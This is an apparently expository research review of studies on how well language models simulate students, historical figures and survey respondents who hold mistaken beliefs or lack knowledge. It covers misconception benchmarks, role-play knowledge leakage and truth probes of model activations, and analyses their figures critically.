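School mathematics makes better test material than beliefs about whales, because a mistaken rule gives a definite wrong answer. Suppose a student thinks that √(a² + b²) = a + b. When x is 3, the student will calculate √(x² + 4) as 3 + 2 = 5, although the right answer is √13, or about 3.61. The model has stored a correct method here rather than a single fact, but the conflict is similar.

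Chen, Liu and Sonkar (*MalruleLib*, 2026) wrote programs for 101 documented misconceptions to compute the answer a student with each one would give to any suitable problem. They then described a misconception to nine models and told them to apply it. On average, the models gave the student's answer 32.3% of the time, although they solved 65.7% of the problems when asked for the correct answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 39.6% and 70.4%.

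The score measures only whether a reply matched the student's answer. A miss could be the right answer, a misapplied rule or an arithmetic slip, so misses alone don't show that the models' knowledge of the right answer affected their replies. Chen and colleagues think that models have difficulty turning a description into a procedure, and that instruction tuning encourages them to correct mistakes instead of imitating them.

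One of their results counts against leakage as the main cause. They showed gpt-oss-120b one wrong answer, without describing the misconception, and asked how the same student would answer another problem of the same form. It predicted the student's answer 77.1% of the time, more often than it solved problems correctly (65.0%). If the model's correct method constantly leaked into its predictions, that should have happened here too. Prediction accuracy fell to 56.9% when the new problem had a different form, for example a question about walking distances instead of an equation. Much of the difficulty is evidently in recognising where the mistaken rule applies.

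*Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) uses a scoring method that could separate these causes. It tests 13 models on questions about Python code and sorts their answers into three groups: those that follow the misconception, those that are correct, and those that are wrong in some other way. Only the correct answers could result from contamination.

### Students who accept any correction

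Teachers and developers of tutoring software use simulated students for practice, and a useful one should change its mind for the right reasons. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether models do this. Their simulated student has given a wrong answer, such as 82 − 25 = 63, which results from always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher then responds in one of three ways:

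- *Targeted* feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer, in this case the failure to borrow from the tens.
- *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different misconception about the same kind of mathematics.
- *Generic* feedback says "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

None of the feedback reveals the right answer. A student with a real misconception should mostly change to the right answer after targeted feedback, and otherwise keep the old answer, question the teacher or express confusion. The *Selective Flip Score* (SFS) measures this. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the student changes to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, then

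SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A perfectly selective student would score 1, and one who reacts in the same way to everything would score 0. With the basic prompt and problems from MalruleLib, Llama-3.3-70B had rates of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73:

SFS = 0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10

Even this low score is flattering. The formula can also be written as

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)

which here gives 0.02 + 0.08. Only the 0.02 reflects whether the teacher identified the right misconception. The other 0.08 arises because Llama changed its answer more often after any detailed feedback than after "try again".

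Across seven models, two sets of problems and two prompts, scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. The five Qwen and GPT-OSS models changed to the right answer in 92–98% of cases whatever the teacher said, and none scored above 0.02. Do and colleagues report that models that were better at solving problems had lower scores. That is plausible, but part of the correlation is built in, because they measured problem-solving ability by F_G and the score is calculated by subtracting F_G.

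The researchers fine-tuned two small models on examples of students who gave in only to targeted feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on the MalruleLib problems and by 0.250 on problems from Eedi, an online learning platform. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.447 and 0.090, respectively. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the score raised scores further in most settings.

### What the prompt left out

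The prompt in this experiment attributed to the models a false belief about one sum, but didn't specify the misconception that was supposed to have produced it. It contained the problem, the wrong answer, and the sentence "You worked on the problem below and believe your answer is correct."

This matters because a student can arrive at 63 through a mistaken rule or through carelessness. A careless student who hears "try again" should find the right answer, so a high rate of change after generic feedback is a failure only if the prompt rules out carelessness. The study also has no comparison with real students, so it doesn't show how selective they would be.

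Two of the study's results weaken this objection without removing it. In one version, the simulated student first had to explain the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that matched the intended misconception, so they could often work out a suitable one, but they then abandoned it as readily as before. The fine-tuned models also became selective even though the prompt still didn't name the misconception. The problem, the wrong answer and the feedback therefore contained enough information to tell good feedback from bad, though the untrained models made little use of it.

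The experiment therefore shows that, unless the prompt specifies otherwise, these models play students who give in to any correction. It doesn't show that they can't maintain a misconception that the prompt describes.

The model's stored knowledge still contributes to the result. "Try again" contains no mathematics, so the right answer must come from the model. In one example, the student has solved |x + 1| = −14 and got 13, and the misaligned feedback concerns how to handle the terms inside the bars. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the student, replies that it "totally forgot" that an absolute value can't be negative, a point made only in the targeted feedback. The model has given the student its own knowledge. But the prompt never said the student lacked this knowledge, and the teacher had just given the student a reason to think again. The high rates of change are therefore better evidence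 of eagerness to accept correction than of contamination.

A mistaken teacher would make the two easier to tell apart. Suppose the student says 63 and the teacher replies, "Not quite, I make it 53." A model that tends to accept corrections should output 53, one that relies on its own arithmetic 57, and one that maintains the misconception 63.

### Children who know too much

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a capable model to act as a less capable learner. It recommends specifying exactly what the learner knows, but doesn't test this. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations between human teachers and simulated children whose profiles listed what they knew, what they got wrong and how they reasoned. Xu and colleagues call replies *competence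 leakage* when they show more knowledge or skill than the profile allows.

The researchers examined 3,339 replies in 130 conversations, from lessons on addition, subtraction and identifying a mystery substance. Human annotators had found 488 violations of the profiles, or about 15% of the replies. This figure overstates the usual rate because the researchers chose only conversations with at least one violation.

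*Knowledge leakage*, in which the child uses knowledge or methods that the profile rules out, accounted for 36.5% of the violations for addition, 66.9% for subtraction and 55.4% for the science lesson. *Metacognition leakage*, in which the child notices a mistake or learns something against the profile's instructions, accounted for 8–12%. In the remaining cases, the child knew too little or broke the profile in some other way.

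The subtraction lesson is the most relevant of the three because it gives the child a false rule, while the other two mostly concern things the child hasn't learned. Raphael always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. A teacher asks him how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325. By his rule, Raphael should say 315, but the simulated Raphael gives the correct answer, 295.

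This is contamination, because the profile includes the rule, the teacher's question contains no correction, and the answer comes from the model's own arithmetic. In another example, the teacher offers a hint and Raphael replies that he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. The hint suggests that something is wrong, so the model's tendency to accept correction is at least part of the cause. If these examples are typical, contamination is the more common problem in the subtraction lesson, since knowledge leakage was over five times as frequent as metacognition leakage.

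### When the leaks recur

Xu and colleagues then took earlier cases of leakage and presented the teacher's question from each case again in four ways. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations in these two lessons, violated the profile again.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
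| With the earlier conversation in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| With the earlier conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new conversation with its own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Leakage recurred least often when the question came on its own, and this held in both lessons for four of the five model configurations. Testing with isolated questions may therefore underestimate how often a simulated child leaks in conversation. The replayed conversations may be especially difficult because they can contain the original child's earlier slips, which the model then continues. That would fit the lower rates in the last row, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

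More capable models generally leaked less, though the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because it had already failed on these cases. More reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated questions but worse in conversations. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check the profile, but also to work out the right answer, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to help overall.

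The benefit of capability seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' finding that models better at solving problems played students less faithfully. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave their models a written profile to follow, and more capable models tend to follow instructions better. Do and colleagues gave theirs only a wrong answer to defend, so greater ability mainly helped the models find the right one. The studies used different models and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test in which the same models play the same student with and without a description of the misconception.

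### Training on mistakes

Matching a real student is a stricter test than matching a profile. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated replies with what middle-school students had said to their tutors. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini reproduced it about 1–3% of the time with ordinary role-play prompts. Small Llama models fine-tuned on such conversations did so 5–8% of the time. These low rates provide little evidence about contamination, because the prompts didn't state the student's misconception and even an experienced teacher could seldom predict a student's exact mistake from the conversation so far.

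Another approach is to train the misconception into the model, as *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five misconceptions. Training on the mistakes alone also damaged the model's answers to problems where the misconception shouldn't apply. Adding 200 to 400 correctly solved examples quickly restored its performance on those problems, and it still reproduced the misconception 90–95% of the time where it did apply. A model can therefore learn to confine a mistake to the problems where it applies. But training stores the mistake in the weights alongside the correct method, so it is no longer just something the model attributes to a student.

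## Characters whose beliefs are not stated

When a medieval physician treats a fever in a novel, the text seldom states his medical beliefs, so a model that continues the scene has to supply them. Default attribution would give him the model's own belief, that an infection causes the fever. Treating him as ignorant would give him no explanation at all. But he probably thought that something was wrong with one of the body's four humours. To voice him correctly, the model has to set aside its own belief and work out which mistaken one he held.

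For most questions the default is right, since the physician also knew that fire burns and that Rome is in Italy. An experiment in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much people's knowledge overlaps, even across a century. The benchmark asks models to answer as writers of 1831–1930 would have, and describes the source for each question, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. When the researchers shuffled these descriptions so that questions came with the wrong ones, GPT-5.4's score on knowledge and inference fell only from 93.1% to 85.9%, so most of those answers evidently did not depend much on the supposed speaker. Its score for writing passages in character fell further, from 68.0 to 54.3.

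The default fails for different reasons with different characters. The physician lived before the relevant discovery. A typical survey respondent could have looked up the melting point of aluminium but almost certainly hasn't. A fictional detective knows whatever the author decided. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Watson is astonished to learn that Sherlock Holmes has never heard that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model may recall that fact about Holmes, as it can recall Aristotle's opinions, but it has no stored facts about a detective in a new story.

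### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

A model might let Shakespeare discuss smartphones because it fails to recognize that he lived before they existed, or it might recognize this and answer anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these two failures. It has 40 characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional, and the benchmark assigns half to the period before 1900. The questions for these 20 characters cover 30 modern concepts, as well as modern people and fictional characters from their own region.

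One test asks a model playing a character a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you know Beth Harmon?" Harmon is the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, so a model playing Shakespeare should say no. In a separate run, the model again plays Shakespeare and gets a multiple-choice question about who taught Harmon to play chess. The options include the true answer (the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones, and "I cannot answer that question", which counts as correct. The prompt doesn't say who taught her, so a model that reliably picks the custodian is using knowledge stored in its weights.

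The last two columns of the table give the share of cases in which the model recognised the limit but did not decline to answer.

| Model | Recognises the limit | Keeps to it | Recognises but answers: modern concepts | Recognises but answers: modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
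| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

GPT-5.5's 45.2% is an average of two very different results. It seldom answered questions about smartphones on Shakespeare's behalf, but it nearly always answered questions about Harmon. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and characters are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter. The question "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is about Shakespeare's own habits, so any answer implies that he has a smartphone. The question about Harmon never mentions him and could be an ordinary trivia question.

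### What counts as a verified override

An answer about Harmon could be a lucky guess. Han and colleagues therefore count a case as a "verified parametric override" only if it meets three conditions:

1. As Shakespeare, the model says that it does not know Harmon.
2. As Shakespeare, it nevertheless chooses the custodian.
3. As Harmon, it also chooses the custodian when asked who taught her.

The name is confusing because "override" here means that the model follows the stored fact instead of the character's point of view. This report calls that contamination and uses "override" for the opposite outcome, in which the model follows the character's belief.

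In five of the six models, 78–100% of the cases that met the first two conditions also met the third. That is strong evidence that these answers came from the weights, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The counts are a better measure of that, because every model was asked the same 732 questions about modern people and characters.

| Model | Met conditions 1 and 2 | Met all three | All three, as a share of 732 questions |
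|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 47 (78.3%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 519 | 510 (98.3%) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 388 | 388 (100%) | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 243 | 212 (87.2%) | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 234 | 189 (80.8%) | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 101 | 51 (50.5%) | 7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 have similar gaps between recognition and compliance on these questions (78.0% and 87.8%), but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave the true answer. GPT-4o recognised the limit but answered anyway in about 570 cases, and it chose the true answer in only 60 of them, so most of its failures are not contamination. Picking at random among the four substantive options would have produced more than twice as many true answers. GPT-4o may have been imitating an uninformed person's guesses.

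GPT-4o declined to answer the factual question 10.4% of the time when the two tests ran in separate conversations, but 80.6% of the time when it had first answered the yes-or-no question in the same conversation. Han and colleagues caution that it may only have been staying consistent with its own "No". Still, GPT-4o can evidently hold the fact back more often than the 10.4% figure suggests.

The multiple-choice prompt tells the model both to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say, and for Shakespeare these instructions conflict. A model that follows the first answers the factual question without necessarily attributing anything to Shakespeare, much as a model that corrects a user in KaBLE may have understood the user's belief. The options also include the true answer, so the third condition shows that the model can recognise the fact, which is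 easier than recalling it. Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful, such as the one that places Rocky Balboa, the boxer from a 1976 film, before 1900.

CHARM's main limit for this report is that it tests only whether a model can reflect a character's ignorance. The right response is always to say no or to decline, and no question requires the model to give a false belief that Shakespeare held. A model could get full marks and still be unable to explain a fever as a medieval physician would.

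### When the hidden fact is in the prompt

Games and simulations often give a model the whole scene, including what its character can't perceive. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models use such facts in the character's dialogue. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' name for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said.

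If the character mentions a warehouse, that could be a guess, since warehouses are common hiding places in games. So each scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. Zhang calls the result net use:

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

If the twin's hiding place is a basement, a character who always guesses "the basement" is right in one scene and wrong in the other, so the guesses cancel out. A net use of 100 percentage points means every reply named its own scene's fact and none named the twin's.

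Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language not listed for the character, and 72.2 points for speech marked as inaudible. When asked outside the role, most models correctly said what the character could hear and understand. In the language condition, net use was 68.4 points even on the scenes where they had answered correctly. One reply denied understanding the speech while using its content: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying." It then mentioned the parking lot.

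Most proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 9 points in all four main conditions, and they still gave the information the character was allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26.0 points in the language condition, but this fell to 3.0 with more reasoning.

Some of this good behaviour depended on the prompt's format. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed. When Zhang changed the layout, character description, system prompt and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models changed little. Results from a single prompt format are therefore weak evidence that a model will keep a character's secrets.

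Zhang suggests that models have learned from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters fail to notice. Consistent with this, when open-weight models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much (76 and 81 points) as when they played the character (82 and 87 points on the same prompts).

When software replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away", the open-weight models' average net use of hidden information fell from 60.7 points to zero, and they used permitted information as often as before. The software could do this because the hidden fact was a piece of text. This method can't temporarily remove a fact stored in a model's weights, such as who taught Beth Harmon chess, for a conversation in which the model plays Shakespeare.

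The two studies differ in too many ways to show that strong models can hold back facts in the prompt but not facts in their weights. Zhang's scenes mark what the character can't perceive and allow open-ended responses, while CHARM leaves what the character can't know implicit and uses multiple choice. A fair comparison would put both kinds of fact into the same format, with a chess prodigy invented for the prompt in one condition and Harmon in the other.

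### Products the respondent has never heard of

Zhang's twins depend on changing a fact in the prompt. For facts stored in the model, an experimenter can instead replace the real thing with an invented one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated survey respondents in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*. They chose 178 obscure but real food supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, and gave each a made-up counterpart with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. In the prompt, they told each respondent that it had never heard of the item, then asked it to rate the item from 1 to 7.

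Across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, real items with a good record scored an average of 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts, and 72 of the 88 scored higher than their own counterpart. The ratings should have been similar if the models' knowledge had not affected the answers. In a separate test on two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know the real item, so asking them what they knew would not have revealed the difference.

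The effect may not all be leakage, because the names themselves offer clues. "Husk" is an English word that suggests something from a plant, and "humb" suggests nothing, so a person who had never heard of psyllium might also prefer the real name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such inferences from stored knowledge, and had no human respondents for comparison.

Items with a bad record provide weak evidence that the models were not just responding to familiar names. Real household chemicals and food additives with documented hazards scored 0.36 points lower than their counterparts when the question was about the hazard. If the models had only been responding to a familiar name, the real items would presumably have scored higher. Real companies and organisations with a bad record scored 0.44 points higher than their counterparts, but the questions about them were less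 direct. The researchers noticed this split only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

The leak is also small compared with the gap for respondents whom the prompt described as experts. They could use what they knew, and they rated good and bad items at least 2.8 points apart. This suggests that, when instructed to, the models keep most, but not all, of what they know about an item out of their ratings.

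### Simulated people who know too much

Most simulations don't tell the model what a character believes. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) gave models short records of a study in which a named participant, such as Ms. Olson, is asked a question, and had the models fill in the answer. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right figure for obscure quantities, including 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. The researchers called this a *hyper-accuracy distortion*. Earlier GPT models did not seem to have it, so the researchers suspected that it came from training that makes models more truthful.

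This is default attribution of knowledge that hardly anyone has. The prompt gives no particular reason to think Ms. Olson doesn't know the figure, but few people can quote it, and a good simulator would account for that. Other prompts do give a reason, such as the character's age. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who thinks about travelling to the Moon, the child worked out that the drive would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

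Recent models still do this. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, needed simulated readers who would learn something from a science article and so had to know little beforehand. Models that answered directly were far too accurate and never chose "I do not know", and giving them a persona made little difference. (The same happens in reading tests, where Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found that simulated pupils scored 96–99% and real ones 69%, but there the answers were in the text.)

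Soós and colleagues had the most success when they had the model give a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and then draw one at random. This brought the overall share of correct answers close to the human rate, but the simulated readers did not always make errors on the same questions as people.

Predicting what a particular person knows seems even harder. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model picked the same answer as the participant 31% of the time on 36 general-knowledge questions, compared with 25% by chance. But the model did worse than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome when predicting which questions a participant would get right.

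Base models may be better suited to this than instruction-tuned ones. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. The paper also describes ongoing work on a second model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and accepts the first model's answer with that probability. This filters stored facts roughly as Zhang's software filters facts in the prompt, but it has to act on the answer. It can reject "660 °C" for Ms. Olson, but it doesn't supply the wrong figure she would have given.

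### Predicting what the public gets wrong

To predict a common misconception, a model has to output what people believe instead of the truth. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) comes close to testing this. People often misjudge how many of their fellow citizens would give money to fight climate change, and the study had models predict people's estimates in 125 countries. Claude's predictions were off by about five percentage points on average.

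The models' accuracy depended on whether the prompt gave the true level of willingness. They relied heavily on that figure to estimate what people would guess, so the experiment shows that they can adjust a truth they are given towards a popular error. It doesn't show that they can do the same with a truth they have to recall. Estimating a percentage that is somewhat off is also easier than identifying a specific false belief.

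Researchers could test whether a model can infer unstated beliefs by putting new questions to a sample of people, asking the model for the most common wrong answer to each, and comparing its predictions with the results. Errors that nobody has written about would make a better test than well-known misconceptions, which a model can recall as stored facts about people.

### The errors of past eras

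Chronologic has 866 questions based on 187 texts. Some ask for facts that were not available at the time. For example, one asks what a 1924 radio textbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s. The prompt instructs models to answer "insufficient information" in such cases. GPT-4o scored 65.0%, GPT-5.6 92.3% and GPT-6 Astra 96.1% on the knowledge, inference and unanswerable questions combined. These results are consistent with GPT-5.5's low failure rate on modern concepts in CHARM. Recent models seem to account fairly well for what a historical person did not know, at least when the prompt warns them about it or the question makes it obvious.

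Language models do worse when they have to write what a person would have thought. The best score for writing passages was 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. One question asks how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have judged whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and scored 0.16 out of 1. Underwood and colleagues think the answer probably lost marks because it showed too much knowledge of the future.

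If GPT-4o leaked later knowledge here, the leak is subtle. It mentioned no later event, but it wrote as confidently as someone who knew the outcome. People in 1861 could also make good predictions, and one of the authentic answers calls rifled guns "destined to play an important part hereafter". A single passage therefore can't show whether its author had hindsight or foresight. A consistent tendency to favor the eventual winner would be better evidence of hindsight.

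Models also err in the opposite direction. Underwood and colleagues report that models exaggerate what is unfamiliar about the past, with too many *thees* and *thous* and women who are too pious. A model that overcorrects might give the medieval physician more superstitions than he had. As in CHARM, recognising the problem was easier than avoiding it. When reasoning models had to choose between an authentic answer and a weak one of their own, they picked the authentic one 71–84% of the time.

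Another approach is to keep later knowledge out of the weights from the start. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concluded that training on period text alone is the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1930, led the open-weight models in Chronologic when they were measured by the probability they assigned to the right answer. On knowledge questions it chose correctly 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for a web-trained model of the same size. But leaving out later text also reduces a model's ability, and Talkie-1930's instruction-tuned version scored only 22.6% when it had to write its own answers. A model whose training text never mentions ferrite rod antennas may also be less likely to identify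 a question about them as out of place.

None of these scores isolates false beliefs. The answers in Chronologic are meant to reflect what was known at the time, so some may since have turned out to be wrong, but the published results don't separate them. A test could use questions such as how many moons Jupiter has, answered as an encyclopedia of 1897 would answer. The period answer is five and the modern one is more than 90. "Insufficient information" would be incorrect, because people in 1897 had an answer, even though it was wrong. Few texts discuss what people in 1897 thought about this, so a model would probably have to work out the false belief from what it knows about when each moon was discovered.

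## Whether a model speaking as a mistaken character still represents the truth

A model playing a medieval physician may write that bleeding will strengthen a patient with a fever. This text doesn't show whether the model still represents the fact that bleeding weakens patients. Researchers have looked for such knowledge in the model's activations, mostly with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones. During prompted role-play, the best probes can still distinguish the truth from the character's errors. Other probes no longer can, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge.

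### What a truth probe measures

To train a truth probe, a researcher gives the model hundreds of simple statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa", and saves the activation at the last token of each. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds weights that make the following score high for true statements and low for false ones:

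score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activation lies along it. To score a new statement, the researcher runs it through the model and applies the same weights to its activation.

Logistic regression will use any difference between true and false statements. True statements are also more likely to appear in text, and more people believe them. A probe could track either property and still sort ordinary factual statements very well. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier criticism that a probe may pick up what a person mentioned in the text would believe. This is a particular problem for role-play, because the prompt always introduces such a person.

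Schouten and colleagues also found that text in front of a statement changes its score, even when the text is irrelevant. They used school science questions, whose answers a model may have stored, and put relevant premises before each answer. For example, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" came before an answer about when its days are shortest. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters. In Llama2-7B, the replacements typically shifted the scores from probes trained on answers alone about as much as the real premises had. Training the probes with premises in place roughly halved this problem. A persona prompt also comes before a statement, so a change in score after it isn't necessarily due to the persona's views.

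Later layers do use the direction, however. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the premises' activations along it in Llama2-13B, the scores of the answers that depended on those premises changed by up to about ten percentage points.

Another limit, more important for telling suppression from the alternatives, is that a truth probe scores a statement the researcher supplies. If "Bleeding weakens a fevered patient" scores as true, the model recognises the truth when it reads it, but it may not have recalled it while writing as the physician. Truth probes can show that the model still represents a fact, but they are poorly suited to showing that it recalls the fact as strongly as usual.

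### Darwin and fourteen other characters

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) is the most detailed study of role-played false beliefs. It covers ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The study mainly uses Llama 3.3 70B, with a replication on Qwen 3 8B.

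For each character, the researchers had another model write 120 statements that are false today but that the character probably accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The prompts don't give the modern view, so if Llama knows that the aether doesn't exist, that knowledge must come from its weights. The probe scored truths from the character's era at +0.41 on average and both kinds of falsehood at around −1. Llama therefore distinguished truths from falsehoods overall, though these averages don't show that it knew every fact.

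They put the models into character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts from the character's life without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- *Open Character Training* used a short written constitution for the character. The model learned to prefer answers that fit the constitution, and then trained on the character's reflections about itself.

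The system prompt and persona fine-tuning worked well, judging only by the answers. A judge model accepted the character's identity in 98–100% of Llama's answers, compared with about 50% after 32 biographical examples.

Raw probe scores have no natural unit, and the chat format shifts them. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled each score s using the average scores of false and true reference statements, F and T:

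calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

A typical false statement scores 0 on this scale and a typical true one scores 1. If F were −2 and T were 2, a statement with a raw score of −1 would have a calibrated score of 0.25. The *lift* is how far a statement's calibrated score rises when the model takes on the character.

Persona fine-tuning raised the truth scores of falsehoods the characters accepted by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama these falsehoods ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38. Truths from the same eras scored 0.86. Plausible old theories evidently score as less false than simple errors about cities, perhaps because the model is less sure that they are false or because the probe partly measures plausibility.

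The study reports a lift of 0.124 for Open Character Training in Llama. Its more detailed results show that this is the change for falsehoods the characters accepted minus the change for those they rejected, measured at layer 30, so it isn't directly comparable with the headline figure of 0.05. At layer 56, the same difference was +0.201 for Open Character Training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning, a larger contrast between the methods than in the headline figures. The contrast was smaller in Qwen, where the differences were +0.089 and +0.047, respectively.

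### Why the "protection gap" is so large

Sturgeon and colleagues also report that taking on a character "protects" the falsehoods it would have accepted:

protection gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for the biographical examples. A gap of 0.93 seems to contradict a lift of 0.05. But these gaps are in raw score units, and a gap can grow without any falsehood moving towards the truth. The average changes in raw score at layer 30 show how:

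| Statements | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Truths the character accepted | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Falsehoods the character rejected | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Falsehoods the character accepted | −0.91 | −0.07 |

After persona fine-tuning, the scores of the accepted falsehoods barely changed and those of the rejected ones fell by 1.67, producing a gap of 1.60. The scores of simple facts fell furthest. The model is unlikely to have come to doubt these facts, so much of the movement must be a shift of the whole scale. On calibrated scales, the gap was +0.08 at layer 30 and −0.03 at layer 56.

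The numbers in the table also come from a layer where the probe is unreliable. Sturgeon and colleagues trained it on bare statements, and in Llama's chat format it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The table illustrates how a gap can arise, but its exact values deserve little weight.

In Llama, some of the gap doesn't depend on the character either. In the control experiment, 32 biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of +0.88, facts about the other characters produced +0.67, and general encyclopedia-style facts produced +0.33. This fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text can change a probe's output. But in Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

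Truths that a character would have *rejected*, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s, are a better test for suppression. If playing the character suppressed the model's knowledge, these truths should lose more of their score than truths the character accepted. With the system prompt, the examples and persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference, though they measured this at layer 30 and didn't match the two sets of truths by topic.

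Open Character Training did lower the scores of rejected truths more than those of accepted ones, by 0.146 on the calibrated scale at layer 56, compared with 0.039 for persona fine-tuning. The trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The internal drop appeared only with a probe retrained on the new model, because training had rotated the direction that separates truths from falsehoods. Because the model's behaviour also changed, retraining the probe is less likely to have created the whole effect.

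### Challenging the character

If a model only says what Darwin would have said, it may give up the claim easily. Sturgeon and colleagues put one of the accepted falsehoods into the model's own previous answer and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows:

| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
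|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |

Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down might be faithful to the character. But modesty alone would make characters give up truths as readily as false beliefs, and those produced by persona fine-tuning defended truths from their era 64.9% of the time. The model also often stayed in character while it retracted, so it hadn't simply abandoned the role.

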